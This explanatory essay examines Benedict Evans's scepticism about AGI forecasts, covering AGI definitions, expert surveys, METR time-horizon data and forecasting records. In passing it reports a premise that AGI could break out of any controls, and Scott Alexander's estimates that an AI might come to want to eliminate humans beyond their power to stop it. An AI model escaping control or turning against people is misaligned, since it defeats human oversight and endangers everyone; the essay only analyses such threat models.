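# Benedict Evans's "Ways to think about AGI" and his scepticism about AGI timelines

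## Benedict Evans and the essay of May 2024

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. People in the field disagree on a more exact definition and on when AGI will arrive. The technology analyst Benedict Evans is sceptical about predictions of its arrival in his essay *Ways to think about AGI*, published on 4 May 2024. He gives no date or probability. He argues that nobody understands general intelligence, or the AI systems of the time, well enough to say whether AGI is near, and that experts who offer a forecast are going by instinct.

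### An analyst who writes for business

In the McKinsey Global Institute podcast *Forward Thinking on tech and the unpredictability of prediction with Benedict Evans*, from February 2022, Evans said that he took a history degree, worked in investment banking as an equity analyst during the dot-com bubble, and then did strategy work for media and telecoms companies. The Computer History Museum's biography, *Benedict Evans*, lists Orange, Channel 4 and NBC Universal among his employers. He worked at Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, from the beginning of 2014 to the end of 2019, and has been an independent analyst since then. None of these jobs was in AI research, and the essay bases its case on what Evans takes researchers themselves to admit, without discussing any experiments or benchmarks.

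Evans sends a weekly newsletter to close to 200,000 people, according to his home page, *What matters in tech?* Twice a year he also produces a long slide presentation on the industry. It was titled "AI eats the world" from 2024 to the spring of 2026, and the November 2026 edition is titled "AI Questions". His *Presentations* page lists Alphabet, Amazon, L'Oréal, Swiss Re and Verizon among the companies he has spoken to.

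*A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, a 2026 interview in Lenny's Newsletter, describes his readers as founders, investors and people who run companies. The AGI essay reached beyond this group. IADS, a trade association for department stores, published a digest of it, *Is AGI a tangible objective?* (2024), and called the essay "refreshingly honest". Such readers mostly want to know what a new technology will do to their own business, which is the question Evans usually works on. In *AI, tools and transformation* (September 2026), for instance, he discusses the idea that everyone will soon ask a model for whatever software they need, which he thinks misjudges how most people think about their work and how companies change.

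Evans looks for precedents. In the May 2026 edition of *AI eats the world* he sets out a series of "platform shifts", his term for the change every 10 to 15 years in the technology on which the industry builds: mainframes, PCs, the web, smartphones and now generative AI. He does not treat the series as a formula. When the host of the 2022 podcast asked him about virtual reality, he offered two precedents that suggested opposite outcomes. Smartphones began as clumsy devices, improved for ten years and reached five billion people. Games consoles also improved year after year, but only about 200 million people own one. Asked how anyone could tell which path virtual reality would take, he replied, "I don't think these are questions you can know." He said this nine months before ChatGPT was released, so his doubt about forecasts predates the argument over language models and extends to technologies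 that people do not fear.

### AGI, language models and timelines

The word "general" in AGI distinguishes it from machines like the calculator, which is better than any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Beyond that, definitions differ, and people who forecast AGI often have to supply their own.

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, revived the subject. An LLM is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the network is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next "token", a word or fragment of a word. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. To write an answer, the finished model picks a likely token, adds it to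 the text and starts again. Engineers can describe each of these operations exactly, but it is much less clear why so simple a procedure produces a program that can summarise a contract or write working code. Evans's argument depends heavily on this gap in understanding.

Scaling means improving such models by training them with more computing power, data and parameters. The best-known argument for expecting AGI soon is based on it. Philipp Dubach summarises that argument in *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, a commentary on one of Evans's presentations. According to the argument, the gains from scale continue, each increase in size brings new abilities, and there is no obvious barrier between present models and human-level performance, so AGI may come by 2027 or 2028. Dubach attributes this view to Sam Altman and Elon Musk, among others, and does not find it convincing.

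An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. It may be a single date, but careful forecasters usually give probabilities. One forecaster on the blog Astral Codex Ten defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. The same person would give a lower probability under a stricter definition, so two timelines can differ without any disagreement about the technology. Often, though, the disagreement is real. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, two researchers at the organisation, which studies trends in AI, compare their very different expectations. They have the same data and colleagues, yet one of them guesses that their timelines are the slowest and the fastest on the staff.

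### The spring of 2024

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, about eighteen months before the essay. Meta had released its Llama 3 model in April 2024, and Evans had been listening to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, talk about it. Nvidia, which makes the chips that LLMs need, had sold $47.5 billion worth in twelve months and could not keep up with demand.

According to Evans, serious scientists who had thought AGI was probably decades away were now suggesting that it might be much closer. Some people, whom he calls "doomers", feared that AGI could emerge spontaneously from current research and threaten humanity, and they wanted governments to act urgently. Evans suspected that some of this alarm came from companies that hoped regulation would hold back their competitors, though he thought plenty of it was sincere. He names none of the scientists or campaigners, and he was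 describing a debate in which he had taken a side.

### The essay in order

Evans begins with "A Logic Named Joe", a science fiction story that his grandfather published in 1946 under the name Murray Leinster. In the story, everyone has a computer, called a "logic", on a global network. One logic starts to give helpful answers to any request, including requests for an undetectable poison, and people panic until they work out what to unplug.

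Evans then turns to the word "intelligence". He says calculators and databases are superhuman at one thing but understand nothing, while people, and to some degree dogs, chimpanzees and octopuses, have something broader. Software with a real equivalent of human intelligence would obviously be a very big deal, he says. But waves of excitement about it have come every few decades since 1946, and each has ended in disappointment and an "AI winter", when interest and funding collapsed.

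LLMs have set off another wave, and for every expert who thinks AGI might be close, Evans finds another who does not. He believes that all of them, if pressed, would admit they don't know. Disagreement alone would prove little, since one camp might be right, so he adds a reason why neither can know, on which the rest of the essay depends: there is no coherent theory of what general intelligence is, or of why LLMs work as well as they do.

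Evans then warns against defining AGI so that its danger or arrival follows from the definition, and against treating the average of many experts' guesses as knowledge. He adds that even someone sure that AGI was coming would not know what kind to expect. It might be a hundred times more intelligent than a human, or merely faster, or very useful but no cleverer than a dog. Zuckerberg had said that general intelligence would come in stages, one modality (text, images, speech and so on) after another. If so, Evans suggests, people may one day dismiss Llama 6 as only software.

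Evans says that everybody argues by analogy because nobody has a theory, and he offers the Apollo programme as his own analogy. Its engineers knew why their rockets flew and how far away the Moon was, whereas the people who build LLMs don't know how large the models can get or how far they have to go. He concedes that the comparison is flawed because a failed Moon landing could not have ended the human race. He then considers whether to worry about a danger that may or may not exist, or to shrug it off. He doubts that the worried could do much in any case, since the methods are public and the chips will get cheaper.

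In the last paragraph, Evans says he expects that AI will, by default, become "just" more software and more automation, as the earlier waves did, with some pain and scandals along the way. He calls this "the answer I prefer myself".

### What Evans claims, and what he does not

Evans does not say anywhere in the essay that AGI is a long way off, though a hurried reader could take the ending that way, and several passages suggest the opposite. He knows of no reason why AGI cannot be created and notes that it does not appear to violate any law of physics. He writes that the models "do seem to be getting close" and answers "Maybe, yes!" to the question of whether they will get there. He also rejects the easiest argument for a long timeline, that AI scientists must be wrong now because they have been wrong before. He thinks their record is a reason to hesitate but does not show whether they are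 wrong this time.

Evans comes close to giving a date in only one sentence of the essay, where he writes that "on a scale of decades, it will happen anyway". He is supposing there, for the sake of argument, that the doomers are right, and asking whether a ban could work. His point is that a ban would be futile, so the sentence would be a poor basis for attributing a timeline to him.

His later statements have made the misreading easier. In Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, the transcript of a podcast interview, he describes AI as "only" the biggest thing since the iPhone. His "sort of base case" is another platform shift, around which the industry will build for 10 or 15 years, and in ten years' time "it'll just be software". Farnam Street's summary of the same episode turns this into a flat assertion that AI is not a civilization-altering technology like electricity. It omits "sort of" and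 "base case", which allowed that things might turn out otherwise. Evans is partly to blame, because he keeps using the slogan "only as big as the internet". Yet in the 2026 interview where he repeats it, he also calls AI one of the fundamental changes and says, according to a condensed transcript of *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, that "we don't know how any of it is going to work". The page for Evans and Torenberg's *AI Eats the World* (2025), an episode of the Andreessen Horowitz podcast, likewise leaves open whether AI is a platform shift or something closer to electricity. All these remarks concern how much AI will change, which is a separate question from when AGI will come.

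Saying that AGI is far off is different from saying that nobody can know when it will arrive. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 5%. The second is a sceptic in the ordinary sense, because she thinks she understands enough about what present systems lack to judge that the missing parts will take a long time. Evans's objection applies equally to both forecasters, since each would need a theory of general intelligence, or a substitute for one, to know how much is missing.

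Different evidence would also count against each position. If AGI arrived in 2029, the forecaster who said 5% would have to explain that estimate, while Evans could point to his "Maybe, yes!" and say that the optimist had guessed well. This makes his position hard to refute, which is partly a weakness. Fast progress does not directly count against it, nor would slow progress confirm it. A theory that explained what LLMs can and cannot become could weaken it, as could a forecasting method with a record of getting such things right.

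However, many people with short timelines would happily agree that they do not know when AGI will arrive. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI week by week and expects a great deal of it soon, wrote in *AI #195* (November 2026) that AI able to do all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, then added, "We also might not." Someone who gives a 25% chance has already admitted to being uncertain, so telling him that he cannot be sure is no objection. Evans needs the stronger claim that the 25% itself has no better foundation than a feeling, and he makes it by calling the experts' judgements "intuitive and instinctive", as opposed to scientific. Whether he is right depends on how much a forecaster can learn about something that nobody has yet explained.

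## Why Evans says that nobody knows

### The missing theory

When Evans calls the experts' judgements "intuitive and instinctive", he is drawing the conclusion of a short argument in the middle of his essay. It goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody has a coherent theory of what general intelligence is, or of why people seem to have more of it than dogs or crows.
2. Nobody can explain why LLMs work as well as they do, so nobody knows how much further they can improve.
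3. To know how near AGI is, a forecaster would need to understand both what engineers have to build and how far their present methods can take them.
4. So nobody knows how near AGI is, and the experts who offer an opinion are relying on instinct.

Evans states all of this except the claim about what a forecaster would need. He assumes that claim, and it is the part of his argument most open to criticism.

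Evans's point about the gaps in understanding is harder to dispute. He grants that researchers understand neurons and tokens at a mechanical level and have theories about parts of the system. But they cannot work out in advance what a larger model will be able to do, whereas an Apollo engineer could calculate the effect of making a rocket 25% bigger. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, published fifteen months after Evans's essay, a programmer preoccupied with the subject admits, "Current AIs aren't AGI. But I don't know why." The programmer suggests that memory, continuous learning, judgement or insight may be missing, then calls all of these debatable. The post compares AI to the computer graphics of the 1980s and 1990s, when each year's films looked real until the next year's showed what they had lacked, such as hair that moved properly. If AI is similar, people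 may recognise some of the missing abilities only once a model has them.

### Predicting without explaining

People have often predicted things that they could not explain. Sailors used the phases of the moon to work out the time of high water for centuries before Isaac Newton explained, in 1687, how the moon raises tides. In the 1860s Gregor Mendel could predict that if he crossed purple-flowered peas with white-flowered ones, about a quarter of the second generation would have white flowers, although nobody knew what genes were made of. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered how it works, in 1971. So people can know something about a subject without having a theory of it.

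But sailors, breeders and doctors had all seen the event they were predicting many times before, whereas nobody has seen AGI arrive. Researchers have seen a succession of language models, each better than the last, which may help them guess what the next one will be like. To predict a date for AGI, they also need to know how far along that succession AGI lies.

Evans anticipates this reply, saying that some people think AI is in an empirical stage and the theory will come later, as Newton came after Galileo. He answers that we can see the rocket going up but don't know how far away the moon is. We cannot "plot people and ChatGPT on a chart" and extend the line until one reaches the other.

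This answer suggests that Evans would do better with a weaker premise, which is that a forecaster without a theory needs a scale with AGI marked on it and a record of progress along that scale steady enough to extrapolate. Whether anyone can mark AGI on a scale depends on how they define AGI.

### Defining AGI into existence

Evans suggests that "AGI" is a placeholder for something nobody can yet describe. The danger with a placeholder is that people can fill it with whatever properties their conclusion requires. His comparison is with the proof of God's existence by Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century monk and theologian. In plain steps, Anselm argued:

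1. "God" means a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one.
2. Even someone who denies that God exists understands this description, so such a being exists at least in that person's mind.
3. A being that exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the mind.
4. If God existed only in the mind, people could conceive of something greater, namely the same being existing in reality. By definition, they cannot.
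5. Therefore God exists in reality.

Evans shortens this to defining God as something that exists. That is a little unfair to Anselm, who argues for God's existence from a claim about greatness. But Gaunilo, a monk of Anselm's time, objected that the same reasoning would prove that a perfect island exists. Philosophers still disagree about which step fails. A common diagnosis is that defining what would count as God cannot settle whether anything fits the definition.

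Evans sees the same mistake in some arguments about AGI. Someone defines AGI as a new life form, equal to people in every way, then presumes that more computing power would make it far more intelligent, that plenty of spare computing power exists, and that the AGI could immediately break out of any controls. Such a being would be dangerous. But these presumptions are claims of fact about machines, and they are exactly what people who doubt that AI threatens humanity dispute. Including self-improvement and escape in the definition of AGI doesn't show that the machines people actually build will be capable of either.

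The charge of circularity does not apply to everyone who worries about AGI. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, defines AGI purely by the jobs it could do and estimates the danger separately. He sees a 50% chance that, within ten years of AGI, humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given the safety work that companies are doing now, he sees a 20% chance that the first AIs to reach that point would want to. A reader can accept his definition and reject both estimates. Alexander does call the first estimate a "hand-wavey attempt" to combine several others, which rather supports Evans's view of where such numbers come from.

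### Definitions that people can test

Alexander's definition, AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, is operational, so people know what to look for. He gives such AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045, assuming no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no agreement between countries to pause AI research.

The definition is harder to apply than it sounds. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader thought that Anthropic's Fable model already met it, but another replied that Fable still got stuck in loops and wrote nonsense. A third offered Alexander a bet that employment in knowledge work would not collapse by the end of 2027, and others objected that employers take years to adopt a technology. Alexander had allowed for this delay. He gives only an even chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.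 Employment figures could therefore lag far behind the event he is forecasting, so someone would have to test the AI on the work itself.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities. Psychologists derived it from more than a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding abilities that tend to go together in the same people. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory and adapted human tests of them for AI systems. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

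| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
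| Total | 27% | 57% |

This is the kind of chart that Evans had said nobody could draw, with people and OpenAI's models on one scale. The individual scores are good reason to distrust any date for AGI found by extending the line between the models' totals. GPT-5 came out about two and a half years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, so a straight line would reach 100% in about 2029. But GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so further progress there would add nothing to its total. It also scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-4 did, and we can't tell from the rise in the total when that will change.

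The chart also does not supply the theory that Evans wants. Cattell-Horn-Carroll describes how abilities vary among people, but it does not explain what produces those abilities or what engineers would have to add to a machine to give it the ones it lacks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of several families of AGI definitions, notes that the people proposing this definition cannot revise the list of abilities to suit themselves, because it comes from established psychology, but they still decide how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and combine the scores. Different choices would have given GPT-5 a different total. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their score does not directly predict automation, because it leaves out the specialised know-how that many jobs require. An AI could therefore score 100% and still fall short of Alexander's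 definition.

Still others use the word for systems that already exist. By January 2026 the writer Robin Sloan had announced that AGI had already arrived (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argued that language models had turned out to be general, while engineers had built earlier systems such as AlphaGo for one purpose. On 6 September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

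Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, disagreed with Huang later that month, but conceded that without an agreed definition AGI "is whatever you say it is". Thompson defines it as AI that learns continuously. Today's LLMs do not, because their parameters stop changing when training ends. He had recently asked Claude to help him plan a home server. Claude's training data ended in January, before memory chip prices rose steeply, and it kept advising him to wait for prices to come down. Thompson does not count it as learning when the software around a model lets it write notes and read them later, as Claude Code has done since early 2025.

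Thompson's requirement closely matches the table's score of zero for storing long-term memories. Alexander instead treats the lack of continuous learning as something that might delay AGI. If a model with a good system of notes could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it would be AGI by Alexander's definition but not by Thompson's. Nobody has a theory of general intelligence that could settle which criterion is right, so Evans is right that the meaning of "AGI" remains unsettled. But this harms forecasting less than Evans implies, because Alexander could drop the word and still be predicting the same event.

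### Averaging the experts

Evans argues that averaging the answers of many experts does not produce knowledge that no single expert has. Even a statistically accurate survey of theologians, he says, would not produce certainty about the nature of God. He also compares this averaging to the bonds that banks made out of sub-prime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit.

Banks pooled thousands of these loans and sold bonds that entitled investors to a share of the repayments. Holders of the safest bonds were paid first, so they would lose money only if a large number of borrowers defaulted. Rating agencies thought this very unlikely and gave these bonds their top grade, AAA. They had underestimated how much defaults would coincide. When house prices fell across the United States, borrowers in many places stopped paying at once.

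Averaging forecasts carries a similar risk. Suppose that each forecaster's error has a variance of σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread) and that the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in the average of *n* forecasts is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and the average becomes very accurate as *n* grows. If ρ is 0.5, averaging even thousands of forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 30%. Nobody knows ρ for AI researchers, but it is unlikely to be zero because they read the same papers and watch the same models improve. As Evans writes, "They can all be wrong at the same time."

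Four months before Evans's essay, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. In the autumn of 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. They asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, and the average of these curves gave a 50% chance by 2047.

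They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The average probability reached 50% only in 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. The researchers told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. But they told only the group asked about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and they asked about all occupations after asking about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also found the gap in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, and they still cannot explain it in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025).

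A smaller change of wording also affected the forecasts. Some respondents were asked to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their average answer was 17 years away. Others were asked for probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. This is strong evidence for Evans's claim that nobody knows, because if researchers had a settled expectation about AGI, the form of the question should not move it by decades. Grace and colleagues likewise say such effects suggest that even the averaged answers are not an accurate guide.

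Evans is wrong to object that surveys do not create certainty, because Grace and colleagues never claim that they do. Their averaged forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which expresses uncertainty. His mortgage comparison is better than the objection it illustrates. An AAA rating expressed a judgement that default was very improbable, not certain to be avoided, and that judgement was badly wrong. Surveys should likewise be judged on whether their probabilities deserve trust.

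The theologians are a weaker comparison, because AI researchers regularly see new evidence about their subject. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. In the next survey, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out, it moved 13 years earlier. The researchers may have learned from what they saw or been carried away by it, and the surveys alone don't show which.

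A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI more carefully. The system must be commercially available and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert on the survey's panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that did happen, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, also gave an 80% chance and put the date at 2047.

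Alexander's 50% date, published within weeks of this survey, was 2034. Part of the difference comes from the panel's stricter definition, which covers every non-physical occupation and sets a limit on cost, but nobody can say how large a part.

80,000 Hours takes early AGI seriously, but its review of forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, comes close to Evans's opinion of the experts. The review covers five kinds of expert and finds none of their forecasts especially reliable, so together they neither establish that AGI will come soon nor rule it out. It still takes some information from the forecasts, noting that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion.

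## Whether progress can be forecast without a theory

### The rocket and the Moon

Evans prefers the Apollo programme to other analogies because its engineers could calculate the answer to their main question. Someone could have given the specifications of the Saturn rocket to Isaac Newton, he says, and Newton could in principle have worked out whether it would get there. The central equation is short. If a rocket expels exhaust at speed *v*, and burning its fuel reduces its mass from *m₀* to *m₁*, its own speed increases by

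*v* × ln(*m₀*/*m₁*)

An Apollo spacecraft in orbit around the Earth had to speed up by about 3.1 kilometres per second to reach the Moon, and its engine expelled exhaust at about 4.1 kilometres per second. From these two figures, the engineers knew before anyone lit an engine that the spacecraft had to begin the burn with slightly more than twice the mass it would have at the end.

The Apollo engineers needed to know how much speed their rocket could provide and how much the journey to the Moon required. Evans says AI developers don't know how far their models can improve or how far they must improve to reach AGI, so he thinks nobody can plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and extend the line to predict when ChatGPT will catch up.

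Ten months later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a chart that comes close to this. Its work is the best available test of Evans's claim, though METR was not replying to him.

### A scale in human hours

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, saying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longest, making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. They estimated the lengths of the other tasks themselves. Then they ran each model about eight times on every task.

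Models succeed less often on longer tasks. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

probability of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to 50%. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is its "time horizon". The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person would take, and the model usually works several times faster.

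Models' time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, doubling about every seven months. At a success rate of 80%, the horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

Suppose a forecaster starts with a model whose horizon is one hour and asks when a successor will reach 167 hours, a working month. The horizon must double about 7.4 times (log₂ 167), which takes 52 months at seven months per doubling or 30 months at four. If she wants 80% reliability, and horizons at that level are five times shorter, she must add 2.3 doublings, or another 16 months at the slower rate and nine at the faster. This gives her an estimate of when AI will complete software tasks of a certain length. To estimate when AGI will arrive, she would also need to know that an AI with this horizon on software tasks could match people at everything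 else.

Still, her answer about tasks is a forecast, and it can be checked against more than a year of evidence. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models again in November (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's findings that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

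GPT-6 Astra came about 17 months after o3. Starting from 110 minutes, a doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of about ten hours, and a doubling every four months about 35 hours. The seven-month rate, which was the long-run trend, was too slow, but the four-month rate, which Kwa and colleagues had already suspected from the newest models, came close. They had projected that the horizon would reach a working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach that length in the first half of 2027. Evans had ruled out "even just extrapolating the current rate of growth", but extrapolation worked fairly well on this narrow question.

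### Where people are on the chart

METR's chart has no point for human performance because it measures tasks by how long they take people. A competent person given a year can finish a year-long project, so nobody can say whether the human level is 167 hours or 2,000. Forecasters therefore choose a threshold by judgement.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, a researcher at METR, gives a reason the threshold might be low. A programmer debugging one fault has to hold the whole problem in mind, but teams divide a year-long project into many smaller jobs. If every long project could be divided cleanly, AIs that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could manage and carry out projects of any size, and further doublings in task length would matter little. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it.

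Equal intervals on the chart also need not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI measures unfavourably with the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a clear example when he reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase. This undermines claims about how much a particular model improved. It matters less to a forecaster who only wants to know when AI will handle month-long tasks, provided the trend holds at that length.

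Errors in the human timings also matter less than one might expect. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the timings could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, but the horizons grow so quickly that this would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

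The choice of people makes a bigger difference. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long on tasks from METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. It also says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

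Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's benchmark with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the horizons that people infer from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI recorded in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If that ratio stayed the same, real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current pace. But Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If so, the benchmark overstates how fast models are improving at real work, as well as how well they do it now. Kwa and colleagues (2025) found evidence more favourable to the benchmark, since models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Those tasks could still be scored by a program, so Naam's comparison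 is more relevant to real work, though it covers only a few months.

METR's latest tests suggest that models still lack some abilities that real work may require. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. That is hard to do when nobody can quickly tell which answers were good, as in choosing a direction for research.

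### How the forecasters did

Evans could grant all of this and still doubt that anyone forecasts well. Cotra's forecasts give him some support. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of about five to 66. In March she revised her guess to more than 100 hours. The time horizon of a working week that METR reported in November is at the top of her first range and well below her revised guess.

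In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Many came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which he had joined in August 2025. In March of that year, he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
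| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

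Todd found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Events moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which superhuman AI arrives very soon. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It projected yearly revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

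The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

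Todd's timing slightly exaggerates the pattern, because in October he could already mark a forecast for the end of 2026 as too slow if AI had passed the predicted level, but he could not yet mark one as too fast. He says his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue may be too high. Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. But several of the errors are so large that waiting until December could not reverse them.

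Evans can fairly say that the experts did not know, but they erred mostly in one direction, and Todd can explain part of his own error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he judged that it would continue at a rate between the old trend and the new one. Extrapolating the new trend would have been more accurate.

### When a trend breaks

Forecasting from the newest trend works only until that trend changes. The clearest recent change is in pretraining loss, which is the error a model makes in predicting text it has not seen. Researchers calculate it by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

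The closest thing AI developers have to a rocket equation also concerns loss. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power, data and parameters. In their results, ten times the computing power reduced loss by about 11%. Developers can therefore use small training runs to estimate how well a much larger model will predict text.

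In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, measured on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss is in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by about 17% a year afterwards.

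Anyone who had extended the old line in December 2025 would have been badly wrong about the following year. The break is good evidence that progress has become very fast. It also shows that a forecaster can go wrong even with several years of steady data, and anyone who extends the new line has less than a year of it. A similar break came when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress then sped up on three of four measures of capability, including METR's horizon.

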